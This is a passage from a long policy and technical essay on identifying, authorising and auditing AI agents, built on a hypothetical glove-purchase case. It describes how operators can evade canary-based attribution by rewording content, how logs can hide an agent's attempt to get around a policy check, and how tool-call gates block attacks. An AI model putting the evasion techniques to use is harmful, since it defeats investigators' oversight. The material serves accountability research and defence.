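The best-known proposal for agent identifiers is *IDs for AI Systems*, which Alan Chan and colleagues published in 2024. After an incident, an investigator may not know whom to investigate, and someone dealing with a malfunctioning system may not know whom to contact to shut it down. Chan and colleagues therefore propose giving an ID to each instance of an AI system, even a single chat session, and making information about the instance available to whoever deals with it. An aircraft's registration similarly identifies one plane and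 leads to information about every plane of its type. They think IDs are most warranted where an AI system can have large effects, such as when it makes payments or contacts people.

In a later paper, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Chan and a partly different group treat IDs as part of a wider set of shared systems outside the agents. Another part is identity binding, which ties an agent or its actions to a legal person. The set also includes certification, which lets somebody vouch for a property of the agent, such as having passed a security test. With an ID but no binding, the glove merchant could recognise the same agent next week but wouldn't know where to send the invoice.

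By 2026 parts of this existed, but there was no common identifier. He et al. report that leading vendors of identity software register every agent in a business and link it to a verified person or organisation as its sponsor. This helps a company keep track of its own agents, but it helps outsiders less because they would have to know which company to ask.

Google published the Agent-to-Agent protocol in April 2025 for agents that interact across company boundaries. Each agent publishes an "Agent Card", a file that lists its capabilities and how other agents should authenticate to it. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, warn that relationships formed through the protocol carry real access rights but lack accountability structures that anyone can verify cryptographically. The comparison agent's card might accurately list comparing medical suppliers as a capability without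 giving the clinic any reason to trust a particular comparison.

Official standards are at an early stage. In 2026, a cybersecurity centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American standards agency, began a project on the identity and authorisation of software and AI agents. Kurtz and Krawiecka, writing in April, took this as a sign that authoritative American standards were on the way. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, already maintains OAuth, which lets a person give an application limited access to an account without sharing a password. Participants have submitted drafts that would adapt OAuth to agents, but any participant can submit one, and drafts do not have the status of standards.

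All of this depends on someone checking the credential. A service may not check it, and an agent that breaks in through a software flaw doesn't have to present one. Registration therefore works best when an agent needs something from another party, such as a purchase, and that party can refuse to deal with it.

### Finding the account after the harm

Chocron and colleagues ask how a victim could identify an agent that has shown no credential. Most capable agents send what they read to a model on a company's servers, and that company records each call against a customer account. Their protocol calls this company the "vendor", though it need not be the vendor of the agent product. The victim can't see the account records, and the vendor doesn't know which account was involved in the harm. They propose linking the harm to the account with a canary, a distinctive signal that somebody plants to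 recognise later.

Suppose a badly configured price-monitoring agent is overwhelming the glove merchant's website. The protocol has four steps:

1. The merchant reports the problem to an authority, such as the police, a platform's abuse team or an infrastructure provider. The authority places a canary in something the agent will read, perhaps an unusual reference code on a product page.
2. The authority notes when the agent read the page. It sends the canary and a narrow time window around that moment to each participating model vendor, since it doesn't know which vendor the agent uses.
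3. Each vendor searches the sessions that were active during the window for the canary.
4. A vendor that finds a match identifies the account behind the session. It can warn the customer, slow the agent down or suspend it, or return the candidate to the authority for investigation or legal process.

The vendor runs the search itself, so the authority never sees unrelated customers' sessions. The method assumes that the vendor keeps logs linking sessions to accounts, processes requests honestly and keeps them secret from the agent's operator. It also assumes that the authority can get content in front of the agent. This is easy if the agent answers a phone line or a chat window. If the agent chooses its own targets, the authority has to guess where it will go next and plant the canary there. If the guess is wrong, the authority gets no evidence but doesn't accuse anyone.

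The method identifies an agent after a harm, but normally only if the agent comes back. In the clinic's case, the order was complete before anyone knew there was a problem, and nobody had planted a canary. Chocron and colleagues allow any sufficiently long string to serve as a canary if it is unique within the time window, so the false sentence about sterile gloves might work. Somebody would need to have kept a copy, know roughly when the comparison agent read it, and reach the model vendor before the logs expired. The search would lead to accounts whose agents had read the sentence, but it would not reveal who wrote it.

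### When the operator tries to hide

An exact code works well against an operator who isn't trying to evade detection. In tests, Chocron and colleagues recovered every reference code they put into a conversation and every random identifier they planted in a server's response. But ordinary processing, such as an agent summarising a page, can destroy a code before it reaches the model. An operator who knows about the method can also remove codes by having software reword everything the agent reads.

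Against such an operator, the protocol uses what Chocron and colleagues call semantic canaries, properties of the content that survive rewording. In a phone call, these might be the caller's emotional state, a habit of speech and the way the caller frames the problem. None of them is unusual alone, so the authority plants a secret combination of *k* properties drawn from a list of *n*. The vendor reports a match when it detects at least *m* of the *k* in a session. Choosing five properties from a list of 30 gives 142,506 possible combinations.

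The operator may know all 30 properties on the list but not which five were planted. If the vendor needs three of the five for a match, the operator has to remove three of the planted properties to avoid one. To be certain of doing so, it must suppress *n* − *m* + 1 properties, or 28 of the 30. Chocron and colleagues choose properties that carry information the agent needs for its task, so removing them should make the agent worse at it.

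The tests used synthetic conversations, web pages from a public archive, and an agent that attempted fifteen hacking challenges in an isolated environment. The table gives results with five planted properties. "Targeted rewriting" means the operator knew the list and rewrote every property on it that the software found. The last column converts the measured rate of false matches into a number of sessions.

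| Setting | Properties needed for a match | Found, no evasion | Found after general rewording | Found after targeted rewriting | False matches per 100,000 unmarked sessions or pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10,600 |
| Conversations | 3 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1,500 |
| Hacking challenges | 4 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3,600 |

Rewording alone doesn't defeat the method. Targeted rewriting nearly does in conversations, because each property appears in only a few places in a short exchange, whereas a web page repeats its purpose in headings, text and navigation. Planting more properties helps. With nine planted in each conversation, the vendor still found 84.7% after targeted rewriting. The rewriting also more than doubled the messages' length and removed over a quarter of their names and numbers.

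False matches are the bigger obstacle to using the method on a large vendor's traffic. If 100,000 conversations were active in the window, the setting in the table would return about 1,500 innocent ones alongside the one the authority wanted. A stricter setting, with nine properties planted and six needed, cuts this to about 200 but misses a fifth of the marked conversations. Chocron and colleagues describe the output as a ranked list for investigators to review, and nobody should suspend an account because of a single match. An authority could repeat the test at another time and look for accounts that match twice. That would shorten the list a lot if the errors were independent, but they may not be, since a customer whose callers are often angry one day may well have angry callers the next.

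The most knowledgeable operator in the tests also knew the vendor's matching rule and dropped every session that contained enough properties from the list to risk a match. This blocked attribution, but at the strict setting it also discarded 84% of ordinary conversations. Chocron and colleagues regard that as a heavy loss. It would be for a customer-service agent, but a scammer with an almost free supply of people to contact might accept it.

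The experiments used small models and did not include real logs from any vendor. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were also longer than the unmarked ones, which gave the detector more text and may have inflated the results. Exact codes look ready for a trial with a willing vendor, but the semantic version needs testing on real traffic first.

### Registered, but anonymous to business

China's system combines registration in advance with identification afterwards. According to He and colleagues, a person first proves their identity to a service of the Ministry of Public Security, in a process that includes a facial check. The ministry then sends a confirmation and a reference number, but no name, to the State Information Center, a separate public institution. The number is unique to that person's dealings with the Center, so other organisations can't use it to match their records.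 For a company such as the clinic, a business registry takes the ministry's place.

The person then links an agent. The agent creates a pair of cryptographic keys, keeps the private key and registers the public one with the Center. It then receives a credential showing that it has a verified principal, without naming the principal. When the agent calls a service that requires accountability, it presents a proof derived from the credential, and the service records the proof.

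After a harm, the record identifies the agent. A legal authority compels the Center to hand over that agent's reference number, then compels the ministry to match the number to a name. Neither agency learns both the agent and the name, even during a trace. He and colleagues call this "split-knowledge binding". A thief who copied only one agency's database could not match agents to names.

The protection against the state is much weaker. Both agencies belong to the same state, and no technical control would stop an improper request that both of them obeyed. He and colleagues, who include people from the institutions that run the system, acknowledge this, and also that nobody tells the person whose identity has been traced. Oversight bodies also cannot currently combine the two agencies' records to review a complete trace, because someone would then have to hold both halves, which the design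 avoids.

Victims also lose the ability to investigate privately. To find out who owed it money, the glove merchant would have to persuade an authority to start a trace. That may be reasonable for fraud, but seems excessive for a dispute over one box of gloves. He and colleagues present this as a trade-off for keeping identities away from businesses that might exploit them. Their account predates the launch and contains no measurements from use, so it can't show how often authorities would agree to help.

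### Privacy, cost and models that no vendor hosts

The choice of design depends partly on whom a principal has most reason to fear. He and his colleagues suggest that state-held identity makes sense when platforms and business partners are the main threat and courts credibly restrain the state. Where the state is the main threat, they favour credentials that users hold and disclose themselves. They concede that cryptographic schemes in which several independent parties must cooperate to recover a name resist abuse better than their own design. But institutions across a whole country would have to manage the keys, and an absent party could block a legitimate trace.

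The canary protocol requires nothing from ordinary users, but it works only because model vendors already store what their customers' agents read and link it to an account. This makes it less private than it may appear beside the other options. A clinic that would never put its name on a public registry may be sending its supplier lists, and perhaps patient details, to a vendor that stores them. The protocol gives vendors another reason to keep these records.

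The work also falls on different parties. With registration, each agent has to be registered and services have to check a credential at each call. Under the canary protocol, the model vendor does most of the work. Searching for an exact code takes little compute, but semantic canaries require the vendor to run a classifier over every session in the window, for somebody who is usually not its customer. Chocron and colleagues argue that vendors already run similar classifiers for safety. A vendor would still need a reason to answer the request, whether from law, contract or fear of bad publicity.

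Neither design works fully for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (*International AI Safety Report*, 2025) put these models less than a year behind the leading closed ones and note that people can use and modify them without the original developer's oversight. Tracing depends on where the model runs. If an operator rents an open model from a hosting company, the company has an account to search. If the operator runs it on their own computer, no vendor has logs, and Chocron and colleagues exclude this case from their protocol.

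Registration can cover a self-hosted agent because the credential is tied to the agent's key rather than to the model. Under the Chinese system, agents run on the principal's own equipment. A merchant could refuse orders from any agent without a credential, whatever model it used. That would protect the merchant's checkout, but not a person who receives a scam call or a server that an agent breaks into. For those harms, investigators would have to rely on older methods, such as tracing payments, domain registrations and network traffic. Chocron and colleagues think such methods work well enough for individual incidents and worry mainly about the number of incidents to come.

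### Showing that the agent had permission

Verifying an agent's identity doesn't show whether the agent was allowed to do what it did. The glove merchant may know for certain that the clinic's agent placed the order, but not whether the agent was allowed to spend €4,800. To find out, the merchant needs a mandate, a recorded and checkable statement of what a principal has allowed an agent to do.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), by Tobin South and colleagues, proposes a way to provide one. It extends OAuth and a related login standard with three digital tokens. One identifies the user, another describes the agent, and the third is a delegation token, which the user signs to authorise that agent for a certain scope and period. A digital signature is made with a secret key that only the signer should have, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the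 text hasn't changed since. The merchant could therefore verify the clinic's authorisation without phoning the clinic. The paper also proposes translating permissions from ordinary language into rules that software can enforce and a person can inspect.

An agent in a delegation chain should pass on no more authority than it has, and preferably only what the next task requires. The clinic authorizes its purchasing agent to buy medical supplies for up to €5,000. That agent should permit the comparison agent only to receive the search request. Then someone who takes over the comparison agent can't spend the clinic's money.

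Current practice is often looser. Kurtz and Krawiecka describe agents that pass instructions and credentials down chains in which nobody has cryptographically verified the relationships. The IETF's standard for exchanging OAuth tokens does let a token list the earlier parties that acted, but it requires services to treat those names as information only and to base access decisions on the current actor. An investigator could use the list later, but it doesn't prevent the agent's request from going through.

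A principal must also be able to withdraw authority. A credential can expire after a few minutes, or services can check it at every call, as in the Chinese system. Kurtz and Krawiecka go further, favouring systems that grant access only when a task needs it and remove it when the task ends. This limits how long a stolen or misbehaving agent can continue. Revocation cannot undo an order the merchant has already shipped, and the clinic didn't know it had a reason to revoke anything until the nurse opened the box.

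### Payment mandates and the glove order

Payment companies are particularly interested in mandates because card rules are mostly written for purchases that a person approved. Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol in September 2025 with a large group of payment and technology companies. The original version uses signed records for different stages of a purchase. An intent mandate sets conditions in advance, such as a type of product and a maximum price, so that an agent can buy while the user is away. A cart mandate fixes the exact items and price, and when the user is present, they sign it to approve the purchase. A payment mandate shows the card network and bank that an agent was involved. If a customer later disputes the charge, everyone can refer to the same signed records.

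Under the clinic's arrangement, all these mechanisms could work correctly and still allow an order for the wrong gloves. Narrowing the comparison agent's permissions wouldn't have helped, because that agent never used any authority to spend and only sent back false information. Permissions restrict what agents further down a chain may do, but they don't ensure that the information those agents send back is true.

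A mandate can catch the error only if the clinic turns its purpose into a condition that somebody checks against a reliable source. The wording makes a considerable difference:

| What the clinic signs | Would it stop the order? |
|---|---|
| Medical supplies, up to €5,000 | No. The gloves meet both conditions. |
| Sterile surgical gloves, up to €5,000 | Not if the agent accepts the web page as proof that they are sterile. |
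| Gloves that the merchant itself certifies as sterile, up to €5,000 | Yes, if software requires the merchant's signed statement before payment and the merchant is honest. |
| This exact cart of gloves, €4,800 | Perhaps. A person who reads the product description might notice. |

The third version looks best. An honest merchant would decline to certify the gloves as sterile, and the sale would fail. A dishonest one would have signed a false statement, so the clinic would know whom to pursue. But the clinic has to think in advance of sterility, size, expiry date, latex allergies and anything else that could make a glove useless. People leave most of this unsaid when they send a colleague to buy something. No mandate will cover everything, so agents that buy for unusual or dangerous purposes will still need a person to check the cart.

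An incomplete mandate can still be useful evidence. If the clinic signed the second version, the record shows that it asked for sterile gloves and that the failure came later. If it signed the first, the vendor can reasonably cite the clinic's vague instructions. In either case, the signature proves only what the clinic authorised in writing, and whether the clinic must pay the merchant depends on the law of agency and contract.

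### Bills in the US Congress

Two bills from the summer of 2026 would make AI agents in the United States easier to identify. Senator Mark Warner introduced S. 5051, the AI AGENT Act, on 21 July. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, it would give users of large online platforms a right to appoint an agent to act for them, and platforms would have to admit these agents on fair terms. In exchange, the agents' providers would register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which could remove those that broke the rules. A summary of the earlier draft by Warner's office, *AI AGENT Act*, adds that an agent would have to make clear to other websites that it has valid authorisation.

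The bill would have NIST identify open protocols for delegating limited authority to an agent, revoking it and checking the agent's identity, or develop them where none exist. NIST could draw on the IETF's work. This would give official backing to much of what South and colleagues propose. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, however, the bill leaves open when an agent can legally bind its user and who bears the loss when an authenticated agent acts without authority. The bill also focuses on consumer agents and large platforms, so it would probably not cover a clinic's order from a small merchant. It is pending before the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, according to the firm's summary.

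Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler followed on 3 September with the Stop Rogue AI Act. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* reports that NIST would have a year after enactment to write standards for deploying agents securely, including tamper-proof logs of their actions. Organisations would keep a continuous, machine-readable inventory of their agents. The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, though the bill would press companies bidding for new federal contracts to meet them. Axios cautions that other AI bills have made little progress in this Congress. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced a third bill on 1 October. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes it as addressing civil and criminal liability for hacking by agents rather than identifying them.

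FTC registration would have done little to help RubyGems, because agents that exploit a flaw in a server don't need the access that a platform gives registered agents. An inventory might have helped more. A developer with an up-to-date list of its agents and the outside systems each had contacted could have searched that list for RubyGems in May, when the registry was publicly reporting an attack.

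## What a record of an agent's actions must show

Suppose the clinic knows which agent placed the glove order and has a copy of the mandate it signed. It still has to find out what the agent did between receiving the task and paying the merchant. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, work out what a log must contain for that purpose. They start from the verdict an auditor is supposed to reach, which they write as five parts:

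V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

Here s is the action under audit, c is the context in which it occurred, and ν is either "comply" or "violate" under a stated rule. The symbol r is the responsible component or chain of components, and σ is the log's protection against alteration. A full verdict on the glove order might read: "The agent ordered gloves for €4,800 (s) after one query to the comparison agent and with no human approval (c). The order broke the clinic's rule on sterile goods (ν). The agent relied on the comparison agent's answer (r). This account comes from a log that the vendor signed (σ)."

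Each part depends on a different property of the log: action recoverability, lifecycle coverage, policy checkability, responsibility attribution and evidence integrity. Nian and colleagues claim that no agent system can be accountable without all five. This is true under their definition of accountability, which requires that an auditor can determine compliance and assign responsibility. Under Bovens's definition, a vendor without logs can still be accountable, though the forum has much worse information.

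### What happened, and in what context

*Action recoverability* concerns actions relevant to some rule, such as payments, database queries, approvals and messages to other agents. Nian and colleagues measure it in two parts, because a log can list every action and still be useless if it lacks the necessary details. Coverage is the share of relevant actions that appear in the log. Fidelity is the average share of necessary details that the log keeps for the actions it covers.

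Suppose the relevant actions in the glove purchase are the search request, the comparison agent's answer, the order and the payment. A log that lists all four has full coverage. If an investigator needs five details about each action and the log records only two, the time and the name of the tool, its fidelity is 40%. The clinic would learn that an answer arrived at 10:02, but not that it contained the word "sterile".

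*Lifecycle coverage* means that the record covers the stages of a task, including the retries, fallbacks, approvals and handoffs that ordinary logs often omit. In one of the paper's examples, an agent queries customer records and then sends an email. The log includes both actions, but not that a policy check blocked the agent's first email and a person approved a modified version. Without those stages, an auditor can't tell a clean run from an attempt to get around the check.

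The share of stages covered can be misleading, since a log that misses one stage in ten may have lost a single step or a thousand. Nian and colleagues therefore also measure how much the missing stages contained. They don't resolve whether a log without an approval stage means that nobody approved the order or that nobody recorded the approval. Entries that mark the start and end of each stage would help to distinguish the two cases.

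### How one missing field makes a rule undecidable

*Policy checkability* is the property that designers are most likely to overlook, because a log can look complete without it. For example, the clinic's agent may pay for surgical gloves only if the merchant itself has stated that they are sterile. An auditor therefore needs to know what the product was and who, if anyone, called it sterile. If the log says "surgical gloves, sterile: yes" and gives the price, the time, the model version and the delivery address, but not the source of the claim, the auditor can't tell whether the order complied with the rule.

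Nian and colleagues call this third outcome undecidable and write it ⊥. They prove that a rule is undecidable from a log if it requires a field that none of the relevant entries contains. The auditor still could not decide the rule if the vendor added ten thousand entries about other orders or recorded every price the agent considered.

They admit that the result isn't deep, and it follows almost directly from calling the field "required". Whether a field is required can depend on the case. If the clinic demanded the merchant's statement only for orders above €1,000, an auditor could clear a €200 order without knowing the source of anything. A designer should therefore work backwards from the hardest case a rule might have to settle. "Undecidable" applies only to the log in question, and the merchant's archived product page might still settle the matter.

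The paper's measure of checkability is the share of rules for which the log shows whether the agent complied. This gives every rule equal weight, so a vendor could truthfully report nine out of ten even if the missing rule is the one on sterile goods. The framework also covers only rules that software can check mechanically, which excludes an instruction such as "Buy gloves that our surgeons would be happy with", however good the log.

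### Who was involved

*Responsibility attribution* requires a record that traces an action from whatever carried it out back to the principal. Suppose a clinic's purchasing agent uses a payment service to charge the clinic's card. A log that shows only that the payment service charged the card is incomplete. A complete record would also show the purchasing agent and the clinic.

The comparison agent doesn't fit on that chain because it only supplied information. For such cases, Nian and colleagues replace the chain with a graph whose arrows mean that one component's output affected another's action. Both methods identify a component, but a forum still has to decide which person or company should answer for it.

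### Protection against alteration

The other four properties are of little use if someone can edit the log undetected, so Nian and colleagues treat *evidence integrity* as the foundation. They define four levels of integrity, and the last column of the table gives the main weakness that remains at each level.

| Level | Protection | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Anyone with access can change or delete entries unnoticed |
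| 1 | Append-only: the system refuses to delete or reorder entries | Someone who gets around the system's controls leaves no mathematical trace |
| 2 | Hash-chained: each entry depends on the one before | Whoever controls the log can recompute the whole chain |
| 3 | Signed: outsiders can check who vouched for the entries | Whoever holds the signing key can rewrite the log and sign it again |

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short value that changes if the text changes. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, describe an open-source logging program that uses a standard hash function, SHA-256. The program computes each record's hash from the record's contents and the previous record's hash. For the first record, which has no predecessor, it uses a fixed starting value in place of the previous hash.

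SHA-256 is too laborious to work out by hand, but a toy function shows the principle. It multiplies the previous hash by 10, adds the number in the new record, divides the result by 97 and keeps the remainder as the new hash. The starting value is 1. The clinic keeps the log.

| Record | Calculation | Hash (remainder after dividing by 97) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Spending limit set at €5,000 | 10 × 1 + 5,000 = 5,010 | 63 |
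| 2. Gloves ordered for €4,800 | 10 × 63 + 4,800 = 5,430 | 95 |
| 3. Payment of €4,800 sent | 10 × 95 + 4,800 = 5,750 | 27 |

Suppose someone at the clinic wants to blame the vendor and changes the limit in record 1 to €4,000, so that the agent seems to have overspent. An auditor who repeats the first calculation gets 10 × 1 + 4,000 = 4,010, which leaves a remainder of 33. The hash in the log is 63, so the mismatch exposes the edit. If the clinic also changes that hash to 33, the second record's hash no longer matches, because the auditor now gets 10 × 33 + 4,800 = 5,130, which leaves 86 instead of 95.

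The toy function would be useless in practice because limits of €5,000 and €5,097 give the same hash. SHA-256 has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash.

### What a valid chain can hide

The clinic can then recompute all three hashes with the false limit, which gives 33, 86 and 34. Every calculation is correct, so an auditor who sees only this log has no reason to doubt it.

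An outside copy of the latest hash closes this gap. If the clinic had sent the vendor the number 27 on the evening of the purchase, the vendor could point out that the log now ends in 34. The copy also exposes a log that someone has cut short. A chain on its own cannot do this, because if the clinic deleted record 3, the first two would still match. Ojewale and colleagues therefore overstate what a chain can do when they write that replaying it can confirm that nobody has truncated it. Their design does allow for sending hashes to an outside timestamping service, which would fix the problem.

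Sending a copy of the log or its hash to someone else protects only the entries that were in the log at that point, and only if the recipient won't help falsify it. A clinic that sends a hash every evening can still rewrite that day's entries before sending it. Nian and colleagues point out that signing the log later doesn't protect against changes made before the signing either.

Signatures mainly prevent forgery by people who don't have the key. If the clinic holds its own key, it can sign a false record as easily as a true one. But if the vendor has kept a signed hash of the earlier record, the clinic will have signed two contradictory accounts of the same day and will have trouble blaming anyone else.

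An outside copy or a signature cannot reveal an event that was never logged. If the purchasing agent queried a second comparison service through a tool that records nothing, the chain would be intact but the query would be missing. The other party's log might show it. A better safeguard is to route every action through a checkpoint that blocks it until an entry has been written, though this works only if no action can bypass the checkpoint.

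False entries are an even harder problem. Suppose the comparison agent sends "gloves confirmed sterile" to the vendor's software when the gloves are not sterile, and the software records the message. Even if the vendor signs the entry honestly and nobody alters it, the signature proves only that the vendor's system wrote those words.

### Can agents keep such records cheaply?

Nian and colleagues offer three kinds of evidence that auditability is lacking but achievable. Their team built all three tools used to produce this evidence, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

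The first tool inspects source code for security flaws. In six well-known open-source agent projects, it reported 617 findings and classed 269 as critical. About 64% involved tools that accept unchecked input from the language model. The argument is that a system with such basic flaws is unlikely to produce trustworthy evidence. This is plausible but indirect, because a program can have a serious security hole and still log every action, and nobody tested whether an auditor could reconstruct anything from these projects' logs.

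The count of 617 findings may also include many false positives. When a later version of the tool scanned OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, automatic sorting marked 615 of the 680 raw findings as likely false positives. Most of those arose because the program is designed to trust its extensions. That rate may not apply to the six projects, but only 134 of their 617 findings were in the tool's highest confidence tier.

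The evidence on feasibility is more direct. Aegis is a gate between an agent's decision to use a tool and the tool itself. It scans each request for signs of danger, applies the deployer's rules, and then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It also writes a signed, hash-chained record. In tests it blocked all 48 attacks the team had selected and wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). Over 1,000 calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of delays were no more than 23.1 milliseconds. A language model usually takes between one and thirty seconds to respond, so a user would not notice the delay.

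The delay measurement is convincing, at least for the setup the team tested. The attack result is much weaker evidence, because the team chose the attacks. Even if they had been a random sample, 48 successes in a row would be compatible with a failure rate of about 6%. False alarms could become a nuisance, since an agent that makes 1,000 calls a day would trigger about twelve. The glove order would probably have passed, because nothing in it looks like an attack. The clinic would at least have had a good record of the payment afterwards. But Aegis captures the immediate executor more reliably than the chain behind it, so the record might not have led to the comparison agent.

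Most of the delay probably comes from the checks and the network. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes another gate for agents' tool calls and times its hash-chained audit entry separately, at 0.73 microseconds. The two systems differ too much for an exact comparison, but the added time is a poor reason to leave a log unchained.

The third tool is meant to identify which agent wrote which part of a text when the logs are missing, which is a problem of tracing causes. Nian and colleagues have not yet done a complete audit of a deployed system, meaning an audit in which a single log supports all five parts of a verdict. They also examined only open-source software, so commercial products may have better or worse records.

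### Approvals and influences

Two other designs record things that a log of tool calls tends to leave out. Ojewale and colleagues want to record the decisions people make about a model as well as technical events. Their log has entries for approvals, waivers of normal safeguards, and formal statements, such as those about licensing. Each entry gives the name of the person who decided, their reason and the scope of the decision. For the glove order, this log could show who connected the agent to the bank account and why. At Amazon, a similar record might have shown who let Kiro work without a second approval.

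Nian and colleagues object that this design follows the life of a model, from training to deployment and monitoring, and says little about what an agent does in a single task. They are mostly right. The example program logs requests to a model and the model's responses, but it doesn't represent retries or delegation to other agents. The designs complement each other, because an investigator needs to know both what the agent did and who put it in a position to do it.

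*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) stores an agent's history as a graph. The graph links each prompt to the model call that used it, the response, the tool that relied on the response and the tool's output. An investigator can trace a bad decision back to its inputs, or trace bad data forward to everything it affected. The forward search would be particularly useful to the glove vendor, which could start from the false web page and look for every other customer whose order had relied on it.

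The team tried the design on a workflow modelled on a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. After each layer, an agent chooses settings for the next, so one mistake can spread through the whole object. The team showed that investigators could use the graph to answer five kinds of question, such as where erroneous data came from. They call the evaluation preliminary, and the live link between the printer's sensors and the simulation was still in development. They give no figures for how often an investigator would find the true source of an error.

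The paper also describes no protection against tampering, so a PROV-AGENT graph could be at level 0 on Nian and colleagues' scale. That seems easy to fix by hashing the entries as the program writes them. Neither design establishes cause, which is a more basic limit. Ojewale and colleagues say that a trail can verify the order of events without showing that one event caused another.

### Where one company's log ends

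Even the best log the clinic could keep would cover only its own systems. In the glove case, the vendor has the agent's instructions and the answer it received. The model's developer may have the text that passed through the model. The comparison site's operator has the web page, if anyone does, and the merchant has the order and its own product listing. Even if every log were complete and signed, the clinic would still be unable to connect the order to the page.

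*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, sorts agent systems by how much common governance they have. In the simplest case, one organisation governs every agent. In shared environments, several organisations accept the same rules, while open environments have no central authority. According to the report, interactions between agents can cause failures that no single organisation's controls can address.

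The same division is useful for logs. A hospital group that runs all its own agents can require a common format. A marketplace can make logging a condition of entry. On the open internet, the clinic can only ask the comparison operator to keep records, or choose one that has already promised to.

Ojewale and colleagues propose a way to connect logs without handing them over. Along with its answer, the operator would send a signed pointer containing the address of its log, the number of the relevant entry and a few harmless details, such as a hash of the web page. The vendor would store the pointer next to the order. In a dispute, the operator could produce the page, and anyone could hash it and compare the result with the hash in the pointer.

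Both companies should also hash the answer itself. If the operator's hash of what it sent matches the vendor's hash of what it received, nobody changed the text on the way. If the hashes differ, at least one record is wrong or something altered the text.

A pointer is of little use if the operator has deleted the page or refuses to disclose it. The clinic could then prove that the operator once held a particular text but not what the text said. So a contract or law must also require the operator to keep the page and produce it. Nian and colleagues list the joint verdict, in which each party holds only part of the evidence, as an unsolved problem.

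### The European Union's logging duties

Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* requires systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These include systems for listed uses, such as recruitment and remote biometric identification, and AI in certain regulated products. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its sale and supervise its operation.

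Two further articles of the Act cover how long logs must be kept. Article 19 applies to providers, the Act's term for companies that develop a system, or have it developed, and market it under their own name. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, they must keep the logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers, according to *Record-Keeping*, aai-institute's engineering guide to the Act.

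None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them, citing late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) gives its publication date as 24 July, with entry into force three days later. The dates now depend on the kind of system:

| System | Logging duties apply from |
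|---|---|
| High-risk because of its use (Annex III) | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk because it is, or is a safety component of, a regulated product (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 |
| Already in use before the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
| Intended for use by public authorities and already in use | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The rules do little to secure the five properties. Article 12 lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, where logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. For other systems, it states what the logs are for but not which fields they must contain. It doesn't mention hash chains, signatures or any other protection against editing. The retention duty in Article 19 covers only logs under the provider's control, so it doesn't close the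 gap between companies' records.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that conventional logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls would not satisfy the Act for high-risk work shared between people and AI, because they miss failures in delegation and oversight. No court has yet tested this interpretation.

A technical standard could supply the missing detail. In 2025 the international standards bodies ISO and IEC had a draft standard on logging by AI systems, ISO/IEC 24970. But even a strict standard might not help the clinic, because an agent that orders gloves is probably not high-risk, since the Omnibus makes clear that software meant only for efficiency or automation is not a safety component. For ordinary purchasing agents, logging will depend on contracts, what insurers and customers demand, and what vendors choose to keep.

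### Storage and confidentiality

Text is fairly cheap to store. If each order produced 200 kilobytes of instructions, answers and web pages, a hospital group with 20,000 orders a month would add 4 gigabytes a month, and keeping six months of that would cost very little. Screenshots and video would take far more space, and a large vendor would have to store records for all its customers. Ojewale and colleagues worry more about reading the records than storing them. Continuous use can produce millions of records, so investigators need software to search them and find anomalies.

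Detailed logs can expose confidential information. A log of a clinic's purchases, for example, contains its prices and suppliers, and may contain patients' names. Ojewale and colleagues recommend keeping as little personal content as possible, preferring metadata to full text, and recording who opens the logs. They also warn against using the logs to watch employees.

A common compromise is to store a hash in place of the text. This is adequate if someone else will reliably keep the original, but nobody can recover a deleted web page from its hash. For the glove order, the evidence that mattered was the word "sterile" and its source. A sensible vendor would keep the full text of anything from outside that its agent relied on to spend money, and only hashes of most other material. Hashes also don't always hide their contents. For example, if a hash covers only a six-digit patient number, anyone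 can find the number in a moment by trying every possibility, so the program should add a secret random value before hashing.

Erasing personal data can also conflict with a chain that is meant to be permanent. If a chained entry contains a patient's name, deleting the name breaks the chain. The vendor can avoid this by storing the text separately and chaining only its hash. If it later deletes the text on request, the rest of the log stays verifiable, but an auditor can no longer read that entry. Nian and colleagues concede that they have not established which privacy measures would leave enough evidence for an audit. The answer is probably different for records about a box of gloves than for records about a patient's treatment, so a clinic should decide what to keep before it connects the agent.

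## Which step caused the harm, and what the agent's stated reasons prove

Even with complete logs of the glove order from every company involved, the clinic would know only what happened and in what order. It would still have to work out which step caused the harm, whose agent took it, and why. Rerunning the order with one step changed can help identify the cause, and identity records can help establish whose agent acted. The agent's reasons are harder to establish because the main evidence for them is usually text that the agent itself generated.

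### Supposing that one step had been right

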